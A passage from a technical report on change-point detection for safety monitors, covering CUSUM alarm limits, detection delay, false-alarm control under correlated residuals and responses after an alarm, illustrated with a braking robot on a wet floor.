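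Switching policies changes the average profit even if demand is constant, so the old reference mean no longer applies. The state-action residual avoids this problem as long as its reference data include the test manoeuvre. But unlike a full warehouse, the manoeuvre has to be safe under the suspected shift.

### What an alarm tells the operator

An alarm is more useful if it helps the operator decide which aisle to close or which part to inspect. The methods differ considerably in the information they provide for that decision.

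| Method | When the change began | Where or in which variable |
|---|---|---|
| GLR test | The start with the most evidence | The affected region or variable, with separate statistics; also the size |
| Two-window test | Roughly within the recent window | The range of values where the samples differ most |
| Conformal martingale or e-detector | The start with the most accumulated evidence | Only the direction, unless run separately by region or variable |
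| Alegre and colleagues | The last time the statistic was zero | A known context, or an unknown one; model errors show the variable |
| Canonaco and colleagues | To within several learning iterations | Nothing; they leave diagnosis to future work |
| Li and colleagues | The start of the latest stable stretch | The states and actions whose Q-values differ most |

Separate GLR tests for each variable and aisle help identify the cause. A wet floor raises the speed error during braking in one aisle and leaves the heading almost unchanged, while a misaligned wheel disturbs the heading in every aisle.

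The estimated start also determines which data are safe to use for repair, because older data were collected on the old floor. Vovk and colleagues suggest running a betting test backwards from the newest sample until it detects a difference. In the brake-test series, a start at sample 6 has 0.58 more evidence than a start at sample 5, which makes it only 1.8 times as likely. Because the estimate is this uncertain, an operator collecting data for a new critic should leave out a few samples on either side of the estimated change.

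## Trading false alarms against detection delay

Raising the limit on a control chart makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. With independent samples, the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the detection delay grows only linearly. For a CUSUM that receives 10 readings a second and looks for a shift of one standard deviation, going from one false alarm every minute and a half to one a day adds about 1.4 seconds to the detection delay, which may be too long depending on what the machine is doing at the time.

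*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 samples. One alarm limit detects the change 60 samples after it happens. Half that limit would react sooner, but it gives a false alarm at sample 112. A delay of 60 samples is one second for a sensor read 60 times a second and two months for a daily measurement. For the braking robot, a sample may be a time step or a whole approach to the wall, so every figure below needs its unit.

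### Measuring false alarms and delay

The average run length (ARL) without a shift is the mean number of samples before a false alarm. Operators often care more about the probability of at least one false alarm during a mission of N samples:

P = 1 − exp(−N/ARL)

The formula assumes that a false alarm is equally likely at every moment. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that this assumption becomes more accurate for common procedures, including the CUSUM, as the ARL grows. A chart that averages one false alarm a day has a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an ARL of about 100 days.

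False-alarm rates per sample and per mission are easy to confuse. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies a monitor that processes a language model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to detect the start of a fabricated claim. A typical text has about 120 tokens, so limiting false alarms to 1% of texts requires a false-alarm rate near 1 in 10,000 per token.

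An average can also hide early false alarms. Suppose one robot in ten has poor reference data and raises an alarm within its first 10 samples, while the others run for 1,110 samples on average. The overall ARL is 1,000, so the formula gives a 1% risk of a false alarm in the first 10 samples, but the true risk is 10%. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, therefore recommend a stricter criterion for data that are not independent and identically distributed. It limits the probability of a false alarm in each window of a fixed length, given that none has occurred before the window.

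A limit on the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's entire life is stricter still, and the betting monitors in the previous section can satisfy it. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that such a limit implies an infinite ARL. A large finite ARL does not guarantee such a limit. For example, a rule that raises an alarm with probability 1/1,000 at every sample has an ARL of 1,000 but is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

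Detection delay also has more than one definition, because it depends on the chart's value when the shift begins. Gary Lorden's 1971 measure uses the worst start time and the worst possible sequence of samples before it. Moshe Pollak's 1985 measure also uses the worst start time but averages over the earlier samples, given that no alarm has yet occurred. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider Lorden's measure too pessimistic for practical use. For a CUSUM that starts at zero, the two measures give the same delay. The alarm comes slightly sooner if the sum is above zero when the shift begins, so the worst case is a shift that begins with the sum at zero, its minimum. A shift at the first sample always meets this condition.

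### Lorden's bound

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how much evidence each sample supplies once the shift has happened. It is the average, over samples taken after the shift, of the log-likelihood ratio ln f₁(z)/f₀(z). For normal residuals that ratio is δ·(z − δ/2), and z averages δ after the shift, so

D = δ²/2

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per sample. In the robot's brake test, dust gives about 0.8 and water 8.8.

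Lorden proved that, as the ARL grows, the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches

delay ≈ ln(ARL)/D

and that the CUSUM achieves it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out the argument. Suppose the designer wants an ARL of at least γ and puts the limit at ln γ nats. A test that begins at one fixed sample and adds up log-likelihood ratios has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever reaching that limit without a shift, because data that favour a shift by ln γ nats are γ times less probable without one. The CUSUM in effect starts such a test at every sample and raises an alarm when the first of them succeeds. At most one starting point in γ leads to success, so the mean wait is at least γ samples. After a shift, the sum gains D nats per sample on average and reaches the limit after about ln(γ)/D samples.

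The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule can do much better. Informally, suppose a rule usually raises its alarm after E nats of evidence. Without a shift, evidence that strong still turns up by chance about once in e^E opportunities. If E is well below ln γ, the rule gives false alarms more often than the designer allows.

In 1986, George Moustakides proved, without assuming a large ARL, that a CUSUM whose limit gives exactly the required ARL has the smallest worst-case delay, by Lorden's measure, of any rule that meets the requirement. Ritov published a different proof in 1990, which *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) uses. The theorem assumes independent samples and known distributions, and it depends on how delay is measured. According to Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the shortest average delay if the monitor restarts after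 every false alarm and the shift comes only after many of them.

A chart tuned to the wrong shift wastes some of the evidence. Itkin derives a version of Lorden's formula for any score, replacing D with the rate at which the score uses the available evidence. For a CUSUM of normal residuals with allowance k and a mean of μ after the shift, this rate is 2k·(μ − k), which equals D if k = μ/2 and is smaller otherwise. With k = 0.5, the rate for water is 3.7 nats per sample, less than half of the 8.8 available. If μ is below k, the rate is negative and the formula no longer applies.

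Itkin's measurements show how far a learned monitor can be from the bound on detection delay. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound was 1.3 tokens. The learned detector caught fewer than a third of the fabrications and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. When the misses were also accounted for, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The learned score used only 1/4.5 of the evidence in its inputs. These figures come from text, not from a safety critic, but averaging a safety monitor's delay only over the shifts it detected would understate the delay in the same way.

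Detection can also take longer when less is known about the distribution before the shift. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) assumes only that the samples lie in a bounded range and that their mean before the shift is at most m. D then becomes the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any distribution that satisfies the assumption. This is at most the original D, so the best achievable delay is at least as long. For yes-or-no outcomes the delay does not increase, because their mean determines their distribution.

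### Choosing the limit

Lorden's formula gives the cost of a rarer false alarm, but it is too rough for setting a limit. David Siegmund's approximation from 1985 works for both the ARL without a shift and the delay:

ARL ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1]/(2Δ²)

where Δ is the mean of z minus k, and b = h + 1.166. When Δ is zero, the result is b². The approximation treats the sum as a continuous random motion with a floor at zero. The added 1.166 corrects for the fact that a real sum moves in jumps and overshoots its limit. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) chose this approximation mainly for its simplicity.

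Without a shift, Δ is negative, and the exponential term dominates. After a shift larger than k, Δ is positive, and the exponential soon vanishes, leaving a delay that grows in a straight line with b. With k = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the results are:

| Limit h | Samples between false alarms | At 10 samples a second | Delay in samples | ln(ARL)/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 34 seconds | 8.3 | 11.6 |
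| 5 | 938 | 94 seconds | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 32 minutes | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| 11.8 | 864,000 | 1 day | 24 | 27.3 |
| 16.4 | 86 million | 100 days | 33 | 36.5 |

The last column is higher than the actual delay, which is possible because Lorden's lower bound is asymptotic. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as the ARL grows, but their difference stays near 3.4 samples. The formula therefore predicts the extra delay from a higher ARL better than it predicts the total delay. Each doubling of the ARL adds 1.4 samples of delay.

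Setting h to ln(ARL), as the proof does, meets the target ARL but makes the threshold higher than necessary. For an ARL of 938 it gives h = 6.8, and the chart then averages about 6,000 samples between false alarms. In reinforcement learning, Alegre and colleagues use the same rule to justify their limit. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) gives the threshold ln(2m/α), which Lai proposed in 1998 to limit the probability of a false alarm within a window of m samples to α. For a one-day window and α = 1%, this threshold is 19.0, compared with 16.4 in the table, and it adds about 5 samples to the delay.

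Siegmund's approximation agrees well with the published values for moderate shifts. For h = 5, the two-sided chart in the earlier comparison averaged 465 samples between false alarms, so each side alone averages about 930, close to the approximation's 938. The approximation is less accurate for a shift of four standard deviations, where it gives a delay of 1.7 samples and the published value is 2.0.

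If the residuals are clearly not normal, the operator can calculate the ARL numerically. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), which runs a CUSUM on model residuals to find faulty or attacked sensors in control systems, divides the range of the sum into small intervals. The operator uses the distribution of the residuals to calculate the probability of moving from each interval to every other. The mean time to an alarm from any interval is one sample plus the average of the mean times from the intervals that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. This gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly, so the operator can try different limits until one gives the desired false-alarm rate.

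### Small shifts

A chart with few false alarms can be extremely slow to detect a shift smaller than its allowance. The next table compares two charts that each average one false alarm per 864,000 samples.

| Chart | Delay for a shift of 0.25 | Delay for a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 11.8 | 5,200 samples | 24 samples |
| k = 0.125, h = 39.7 | 295 samples | 46 samples |

At 10 samples a second, the first chart takes almost nine minutes to detect the small shift and the second takes 30 seconds. The first chart's sum tends to fall even after the small shift, so its detection delay, like the time between false alarms, grows exponentially with the limit. On the larger shift, the second chart takes 22 samples, or about two seconds, longer than the first.

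Running both charts together gets most of the benefit of each. To keep total false alarms to at most one a day, the operator doubles each chart's ARL. The delay is then at most about 317 samples for the small shift and 25 for the large one. A shift of 0.25 matters only if it uses up a significant part of the safety margin, so the smallest shift worth detecting should be chosen from the filter's margin in metres.

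### From delay to exposure

A detection delay is acceptable if the machine can still avoid failure when the delay ends. The available time runs from the first sample that contains evidence of the shift to the last state from which the backup policy still works. The system must compute and raise the alarm and switch to the backup policy within that time.

On the wet floor, a complete stop from 2 m/s takes 1.02 s, or about 10 samples at 10 per second. A chart that takes 24 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation therefore needs more than two complete stops to raise an alarm for a shift of that size. Water is much easier to detect. If we ignore noise and assume the normal spread stays at 0.030 m, the chart with h = 11.8 raises an alarm on the fourth sample of a wet stop.

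Even that is too late for the first emergency stop, because the robot hits the wall 0.19 s after the filter starts to brake, before the second sample is complete. An instant alarm would not help, since the collision is already unavoidable when braking starts. Cruising produces no residual, so no informative samples arrive within the time budget.

The brake test at 3 m provides one informative sample within the budget, so the operator trades false alarms against the probability of detection. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart is the best choice for this because, among rules with the same false-alarm rate, it has the highest probability of detecting a change the moment it occurs. With a limit of 3, the chart has an 88% probability of detecting water on the first wet approach and gives one false alarm in 740 tests. Raising the limit to 3.72 reduces false alarms to one in 10,000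 tests but lowers the probability of detection to about 68%.

A second full-braking step in each test would raise the detection rate to about 97% at the same false-alarm rate, if the errors in the two steps are independent. The test would then interrupt the robot for longer, slowing it to 0.8 m/s on a dry floor.

A time budget should also allow for runs with longer delays. The 24-sample delay is an average, so a budget of 24 samples would often be too short. The standard deviation is roughly 10 samples, and about one run in twenty takes more than 40.

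Some monitors receive no evidence except failures, and their delay has to be counted in failures. Suppose a shift raises a robot's failure rate from 5% to 15% of trials. The evidence per trial is

D = 0.15·ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85·ln(0.85/0.95) = 0.070 nats

For an ARL of 1,000 trials, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 6.9/0.070, or about 98 trials, during which the robot fails about 15 times. The formula overstates the delay here even more than for normal residuals. A CUSUM close to the ideal one adds 10 points for each failure, subtracts 1 for each success and raises an alarm at 34 points. Solving the linear equations described above for this CUSUM gives 1,070 trials between false alarms and a delay of about 45 trials, with 7 failures. Lorden's formula is useful mainly for comparisons, such as estimating that each tenfold increase in the ARL adds roughly 33 trials and 5 failures to the delay.

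Seven failures may be tolerable for a gripper that drops plastic parts, but for a robot that drives into walls they are a strong reason to monitor residuals, which can reveal a shift before any failure. When the shift is one standard deviation, one brake test provides seven times as much evidence as one of these trials.

### Setting the limit from costs

Where failures have a price, the best limit balances the cost of false alarms against the cost of delay. Let C_a be the cost of a false alarm, C_f the cost of a failure, ρ the probability per sample that a shift begins, and q the extra probability of failure per sample until the alarm. If the ARL is much shorter than the time between shifts, or false alarms are rare enough not to interrupt the monitoring much, the average cost per sample is

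C_a/ARL + ρ·q·C_f·delay

Raising the ARL by a small factor reduces the first term and lengthens the delay by 1/D times the logarithm of that factor. The two effects balance when

ARL = C_a·D/(ρ·q·C_f)

Suppose the robot does one brake test per approach and a shift of one standard deviation begins once in 20,000 approaches. Suppose also that the filter must intervene on 2% of approaches, and that after the shift each of these ends in a collision. A collision costs €5,000, and stopping to inspect the floor costs €50. The best average run length (ARL) between false alarms is then 50 × 0.5 × 20,000/(0.02 × 5,000) = 5,000 approaches, which corresponds to a limit of about 6.7.

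| Limit h | False alarms per 20,000 approaches | Collisions before the alarm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | 0.167 | €3,790 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.207 | €2,100 |
| 6.7 | 3.8 | 0.275 | €1,570 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.327 | €1,690 |
| 11.8 | 0.02 | 0.479 | €2,400 |

The loss rises steeply below the best limit and slowly above it. An error in the estimated losses therefore does less harm if it makes the limit somewhat too high rather than too low, at least for this size of shift.

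If a collision can injure someone and costs €500,000, the formula gives an ARL of only 50 approaches. That means 400 false alarms per 20,000 approaches, and there would still be about one collision for every ten shifts. Reducing q can solve this problem, but changing the limit can't. Driving more slowly or starting to brake earlier, for example, reduces q because a late alarm then need not lead to a collision.

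Other cost functions suit other kinds of failure. Alegre and colleagues measure delay by lost reward, the difference between what the correct policy and the old policy would earn until the change is detected. Cooper and Meyn penalize false alarms by how early they come, reasoning that an alarm shortly before the change does little harm. This suits tyre wear, where an early alarm wastes only the tyre's remaining life. It suits floor inspection poorly, because an inspection takes the same work whether the spill comes the next day or the next year.

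An operator with a good estimate of ρ can use it in the test itself. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe Albert Shiryaev's procedure, which calculates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when this probability is high enough. If the change is equally likely to begin at every sample, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. For rare environment shifts, though, ρ is usually little more than a guess.

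### Several monitors at once

When several monitors run at the same time, their false alarm rates add up. For independent monitors with long run lengths,

1/ARL_total ≈ 1/ARL₁ + 1/ARL₂ + …

Five charts that each average one false alarm a day together produce one every 4.8 hours. A fleet of 50 robots with one such chart each produces one every 29 minutes. Monitors that share data often raise false alarms together, so the combined rate may be lower. The probability of at least one false alarm in a mission never exceeds the sum of the monitors' individual probabilities, whether or not the monitors are independent.

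To restore the original total false-alarm rate, each of m charts needs an ARL m times as long. By Lorden's formula, this adds ln(m)/D samples to the delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, that is 3.2 samples for five charts and 7.8 for the fleet. For a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, it is 125 samples for the fleet, even when the charts are tuned to that shift.

An extra signal is therefore worth adding only if it detects some shifts that the other signals miss, or detects shifts sooner by more than the delay it adds. The operator can also divide the allowed false alarms unequally among the charts. A chart that guards against collisions might receive most of them, while a chart for slow tyre wear needs very few because it can take weeks to raise an alarm.

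## Controlling false alarms when successive errors are correlated

Every limit in the last section assumes that each residual is independent of the ones before it. This is rarely true when a monitor records a residual at every time step. The critic's error changes smoothly from state to state and consecutive states lie close together, so if one step falls short of the prediction, the next one probably will too. A gust of wind or an underinflated tyre also affects many steps in a row. On such data, a limit calculated for independent samples can give thousands of times as many false alarms as intended.

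### How correlation changes the false-alarm rate

The autocorrelation at lag j is the correlation between a residual and the one j samples later. In the simplest model, a first-order autoregression, each standardised residual keeps a fraction φ of the previous one and adds fresh noise ε with a standard deviation of 1:

z_t = φ·z_{t−1} + √(1−φ²)·ε_t

The autocorrelation at lag j is then φ^j. A CUSUM adds residuals up, so its false alarms depend on how much the sum of many residuals varies. For n independent residuals the variance of the sum is n. For correlated ones it is close to n times

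1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1+φ)/(1−φ)

This factor is the long-run variance. At φ = 0.8 it equals 9, so the mean of 90 residuals is as precise an estimate as the mean of 10 independent ones.

A CUSUM's ARL grows exponentially with its limit h, and the long-run variance of the errors divides the exponent. For φ = 0.8, k = 0.5 and h = 4, Siegmund's approximation, corrected for the correlation, gives roughly one false alarm every 80 samples, compared with every 338 if the errors were independent. Raising h to 11.8 gives about one every 250 samples, compared with every 864,000. At this limit and 10 samples a second, a chart designed for one false alarm a day gives one about every 25 seconds.

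A Shewhart chart is less vulnerable to correlation because it does not sum residuals. One residual in 740 still exceeds a limit of 3, though the high values come in clusters. But correlation affects every chart by making the reference data less informative. At φ = 0.8, 200 consecutive residuals estimate the mean about as precisely as 22 independent ones.

Sensor noise can have the opposite effect. A reading error that makes the state x′ look safer than it is lowers the residual of the step that ends there and raises the next residual by about the same amount. If such noise were the only source of variation, neighbouring residuals would have a correlation of −0.5, and their errors would nearly cancel in the sum. The usual limit would then be higher than necessary. An operator therefore has to measure the correlation, and at more than one lag. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement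 Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) constructs test noise that depends only on its value two steps earlier. Neighbouring values of this noise are uncorrelated, yet with a coefficient of 0.95 its long-run variance is 39 times its variance at a single step.

### The delay that simple remedies add

The most direct remedy is to raise the limit h, from 11.8 to about 85 for one false alarm a day at φ = 0.8. The exact value is harder to compute than for independent samples, because the chance of an alarm depends on the latest residual as well as on the sum. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) derives two-dimensional integral equations for this case and solves them by random simulation.

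Thinning means keeping only every m-th residual. If the monitor keeps every tenth one, the correlation between neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and ordinary limits are roughly right again. However, the monitor may then skip the only hard braking step in an approach, the one that would have revealed the wet floor.

A third remedy is to chart the errors of a time-series model. The monitor predicts each residual from the previous one and standardises the difference:

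e_t = (z_t − φ·z_{t−1})/√(1−φ²)

If the model is right, these errors are independent. At φ = 0.8, a lasting shift of δ raises the first error by 1.67·δ but every later one by only 0.33·δ, because later predictions already include most of the shift. Each later sample therefore provides a ninth of the evidence it would if the residuals were independent, and the allowance k has to be smaller to match. The following delays are approximate and apply to a shift of one standard deviation with one false alarm per day.

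| Residuals and monitor | Delay in samples |
|---|---|
| Independent residuals, CUSUM with h = 11.8 | 24 |
| φ = 0.8, every residual, limit raised to 85 | 170 |
| φ = 0.8, every tenth residual | 190 |
| φ = 0.8, errors of the time-series model, k = 0.17 | 170 |

The remedies differ little for a small lasting shift, because none can recover information that the data do not contain. For a large sudden shift, the time-series model is better. Water on the floor, a shift of 4.2 standard deviations, produces a first error of 7.0, which a Shewhart chart would almost certainly catch. Later errors average only 1.4, so the chart is less likely to detect the shift if it misses the first error.

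Averaging over a whole approach gives one number per approach, and these numbers may be nearly independent. However, averaging reduces noise less when the residuals within an approach are correlated. At φ = 0.8, the average of 10 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.32 if they were independent. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) measures how much autocorrelation slows detection for a chart that tracks the ratio of two quantities. In one setting with groups of 15 measurements, raising the autocorrelation from 0.1 to 0.7 increases the average delay in detecting a 5% shift from 14 groups to 68, although the ARL without a shift stays at 200. Averaging also prevents any alarm before the approach ends, by which time the robot may have hit the wall.

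### Weighting the steps of an episode

A single φ may not describe the correlation. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper by Ido Greenberg and Shie Mannor, measured the rewards of a trained agent in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Correlations between rewards lasted for hundreds of time steps and depended on the point in the episode as well as on the lag. The variance also changed throughout the episode.

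Greenberg and Mannor avoid modelling this process by treating a whole episode of T steps as one vector. They assume that episodes are independent and follow the same distribution, but rewards within an episode may depend on each other in any way. Reference episodes supply the mean vector μ₀ and the T×T covariance matrix Σ₀, which holds the variance of each step and the covariance of each pair of steps. For several episodes, the full covariance matrix Σ has copies of Σ₀ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the latest episode is unfinished, its block is the upper-left corner of Σ₀, so the test can run mid-episode.

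The uniform degradation test looks for the same drop ε in the mean of every step. For normally distributed rewards X with mean μ, twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between no drop and a drop of ε is

2ε·1ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) + ε²·1ᵀΣ⁻¹1

where 1 is a vector of ones. The data enter only through the weighted sum 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X, so the best possible test raises an alarm when this sum is too low, whatever the size of the drop. For uncorrelated steps, each weight is one divided by that step's variance.

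Take an episode with two independent steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. If both means drop by ε, the plain sum falls by 0.39·ε of its standard deviations and the weighted sum by 1.02·ε, which is 2.6 times as much. Greenberg and Mannor call the square of this ratio the power gain:

G² = (1ᵀΣ₀⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ₀1)/T²

The paper proves that G is never below 1 and that, over many episodes, the weighted test is at least as powerful as the plain mean, even if the rewards are not normal. With a 5% false alarm rate and G = 2.6, if the plain mean detects a drop 26% of the time, the weighted test would detect it 83% of the time.

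Most of this gain comes from uneven variance. For 10 steps with equal variances and φ = 0.8, G is only 1.04. A team whose residuals are equally noisy throughout an approach can therefore use the plain mean, as long as its limit allows for the correlation.

The partial degradation test is for changes that affect only some steps, such as those in which the robot brakes. It computes Σ⁻¹(X − μ), adds up the entries for each step across episodes, and sums the lowest fraction p of these totals. This avoids trying every subset of steps. For normally distributed data, the test's power is optimal apart from an error that shrinks with ε. Greenberg and Mannor used p = 0.9.

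The mixed test runs the partial test, the plain mean test and Hotelling's test together, and raises an alarm if any of the three does. Hotelling's test is a standard method for detecting a change in the mean vector in any direction.

### Setting the limit by simulation

A monitor that tests 40 times per episode has many chances to give a false alarm, and its tests share most of their data. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor used two look-back windows over 50 episodes, which makes 4,000 tests. Dividing the permitted 5% equally among them would require a p-value below about 0.00001, far stricter than necessary for tests that overlap so heavily. Their method, Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control (BFAR), finds the limit by simulating the monitor on reference data:

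1. Choose the test statistics, the look-back windows, the length of the mission in episodes and the acceptable probability α₀ of a false alarm during it.
2. Draw whole episodes from the reference data, with replacement, and join them in the order drawn. Draw enough to cover the mission and the longest look-back window before it.
3. Move through the simulated mission and stop at every point where the real monitor would test, including points within an episode.
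4. At each stop, compute a p-value for every statistic and window. This is the probability of a value at least as low in unshifted data, estimated from a second set of resampled episodes.
5. Record the smallest p-value of the entire mission.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times and take the α₀-quantile of the recorded values as the limit.

In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when any p-value falls below this limit. A fraction of about α₀ of the simulated missions would have contained a false alarm, so a real mission without a shift should have about the same probability of one. Resampling whole episodes preserves the correlation between errors within each episode, which resampling single time steps would destroy.

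Each p-value comes from B resamples, so it cannot be smaller than 1/(B+1). If too many simulated missions reach this minimum, the limit equals it and the monitor can never raise an alarm. Increasing B or accepting more false alarms solves this.

BFAR works with any statistic, so an operator can keep an ordinary CUSUM and use the simulation only to choose the limit h. In that case the p-values are unnecessary. The simulation records the highest CUSUM value in each mission, and h is the value that only a fraction α₀ of missions exceed.

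Some machines run continuously rather than in episodes. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) handles this kind of series with a block bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen stretches of consecutive observations. It runs a CUSUM on the resampled series, raises the limit if the average run length (ARL) is too short, lowers it if the ARL is too long, and repeats until the ARL reaches the target. The blocks must be much longer than the correlation lasts, because each join breaks the correlation.

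### Results in three simulated environments

Greenberg and Mannor trained one agent for each of three environments and then left it unchanged. The environments included Pendulum, where the agent keeps a pole upright, and Humanoid, where a simulated person walks without falling. They averaged the rewards over blocks of 10, 25 or 20 steps, depending on the environment, to make Σ₀ easier to estimate.

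| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Mission length in episodes | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Look-back windows in episodes | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Test times per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The target was a 5% risk of a false alarm per 50-episode mission, which corresponds to an average run length (ARL) of about 975 episodes between false alarms. In runs without a shift, all the tests had false alarm rates close to 5% per mission, even though the rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed.

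Each changed environment had 100 runs. The changes included a higher penalty for using the motors, noise added to the actions, and different masses, lengths or gravity. In every run, the new tests detected a higher motor penalty in all three environments and action noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test had very poor detection rates in these cases. In Pendulum, the plain mean did not detect the change even when the motor penalty was tripled. CUSUM had the advantage of a limit set by BFAR and a separate standard deviation for every step, but its allowance was fixed at 0.5 and it did not use the correlations.

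When noise is uneven, more data can make an unweighted test worse. The later steps of a HalfCheetah episode are the noisiest, and in some scenarios the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test did better with the first 100 steps than with one or even ten complete episodes. Greenberg notes in a blog post on the work that many more episodes did not fully make up for the loss.

The weighted test fails when the steps with the largest weights improve while others get worse. This happened in Pendulum with a longer pole, where the variance differs between steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so a slight improvement in a few low-variance steps outweighed the decline elsewhere. The partial test handled a similar problem in HalfCheetah under stronger gravity, but not the extreme weights in Pendulum. A shorter pole had the reverse effect, and the weighted tests raised alarms even though the average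 reward had increased. Only the mixed test gave reasonable results in every scenario.

The method needs fewer reference episodes than the table suggests. In HalfCheetah, 300 were enough to control false alarms, and 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000. BFAR took about 30 minutes per environment and test on one processor core, and has to run only once, before deployment.

### From rewards to safety residuals

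All of these experiments monitored rewards. A positive safety residual is bad, so the direction of the test reverses for safety residuals. The monitor raises an alarm when the weighted sum is too high, and the partial test adds up the highest entries. Each entry of the vector also has to represent the same thing in every episode. The braking robot reaches a given distance from the wall at different times depending on its speed, so dividing an approach by distance makes more sense than dividing it by time.

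Choosing the weights takes more care, because the least noisy parts of an approach may contain no evidence of a shift. Suppose an approach has 10 cruising residuals, each with a standard deviation of 0.005 m, and one brake-test residual with a standard deviation of 0.030 m, all independent. Water raises only the brake-test residual, by 0.127 m.

| Statistic | Effect of water, in standard deviations |
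|---|---|
| Uniform weighted sum | 0.2 |
| Plain mean | 3.7 |
| Brake test alone | 4.2 |

The uniform test barely detects the water because it gives each cruising step 36 times the weight of the brake test. The partial test with p = 0.9 would have the same problem, but the plain mean inside the mixed test would work. If the designer knows the pattern d that a shift produces across the steps, the weights dᵀΣ⁻¹ from the likelihood ratio are better. For water, d is zero in the cruising steps, and the statistic reduces to the brake test. As with a control chart, the designer has to leave out steps where the critic's output is saturated.

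Approaches that the filter cuts short cause a different problem, because their stopping time depends on the residuals. The filter steps in when the estimated value has fallen, and a high residual means that it has fallen more than predicted, so the approaches that continue are the ones with lower residuals. Using the corner of Σ₀, as for an unfinished episode, accounts for the shorter vector but assumes that the stopping time is independent of the residuals.

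A simplified case illustrates the size of this bias. Suppose the filter ends an approach whenever the first residual is more than one standard deviation above its normal mean, and the second residual has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Without a shift, the second residual averages −0.23 in the approaches that continue. If a shift raises both residuals by one standard deviation, this average becomes +0.36. The monitor therefore measures a rise of 0.59 instead of 1, and it has less data because only half of the approaches continue, compared with 84% without the shift.

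BFAR can still control false alarms here if the reference approaches were recorded with the same filter and the simulation keeps each one at its original length. The monitor should keep running through the intervention to recover the lost evidence. Residuals from before and after the switch need separate means and covariances. The number of interventions can be another statistic in the same simulation.

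The assumption that episodes are independent also needs checking, because tyre temperature, battery charge and payload may persist from one approach to the next. If the episode averages have an autocorrelation of 0.3, their long-run variance is 1.9 times what it would be if they were independent. Resampling entire working days would preserve this dependence, but it requires many recorded days. As with a control chart, a new main controller requires new reference data.

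The last limitation is that a resampled mission can never contain an approach worse than the worst one on record, which matters when false alarms must be rare. Suppose an operator has 200 reference approaches and wants a 1% risk of a false alarm over 1,000 approaches, using a statistic computed from one approach at a time. Almost every simulated mission contains the worst recorded approach, so the simulation sets the alarm limit there. The chance that at least one of 1,000 new approaches is worse is 1,000/1,200, or 83%. The problem is smaller for statistics that combine several approaches, because resampling produces new combinations. For single-approach statistics, the operator needs far more reference data or an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

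No published work seems to apply the weighted tests to a safety critic, so these adaptations are untested. Later work treats correlation as part of the shift itself. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that dust on a camera lens causes a run of similar errors, whereas benchmarks mostly add independent noise or a constant change such as different gravity. In their experiments, existing detectors that score one step at a time failed to identify correlated noise. Their own detector computes features of the whole time series, including its autocorrelation, and applying a CUSUM to its scores reduced the number of steps to an alarm. A safety monitor could similarly chart the product of neighbouring standardised residuals, which rises with their correlation even if their mean and spread stay the same.

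## Keeping the system safe after an alarm

After an alarm, the filter keeps using values that may be wrong until the critic is repaired. Tonkens and colleagues note that after a change that reduces safety, their repair algorithms do not guarantee that the system stays safe during the update. The machine therefore needs an immediate response that works without a correct critic and fits within the time budget described earlier.

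### Five responses and their conditions

The third column assumes that water has lowered the braking robot's friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Response | Condition | On the wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The machine can reach a harmless resting state under the new conditions | Needs 1.02 m at 2 m/s |
| Hand over to a person | The person can take control before the room runs out | With a reaction time of 2 s, the robot travels 4 m first |
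| Switch to the backup policy | The policy still works, and the machine is in a state from which it can succeed | Full braking works but needs three times the dry distance |
| Tighten the filter's limit | The extra margin is at least as large as the critic's error | A limit of 0.68 m is enough at 2 m/s but not at 3 m/s |
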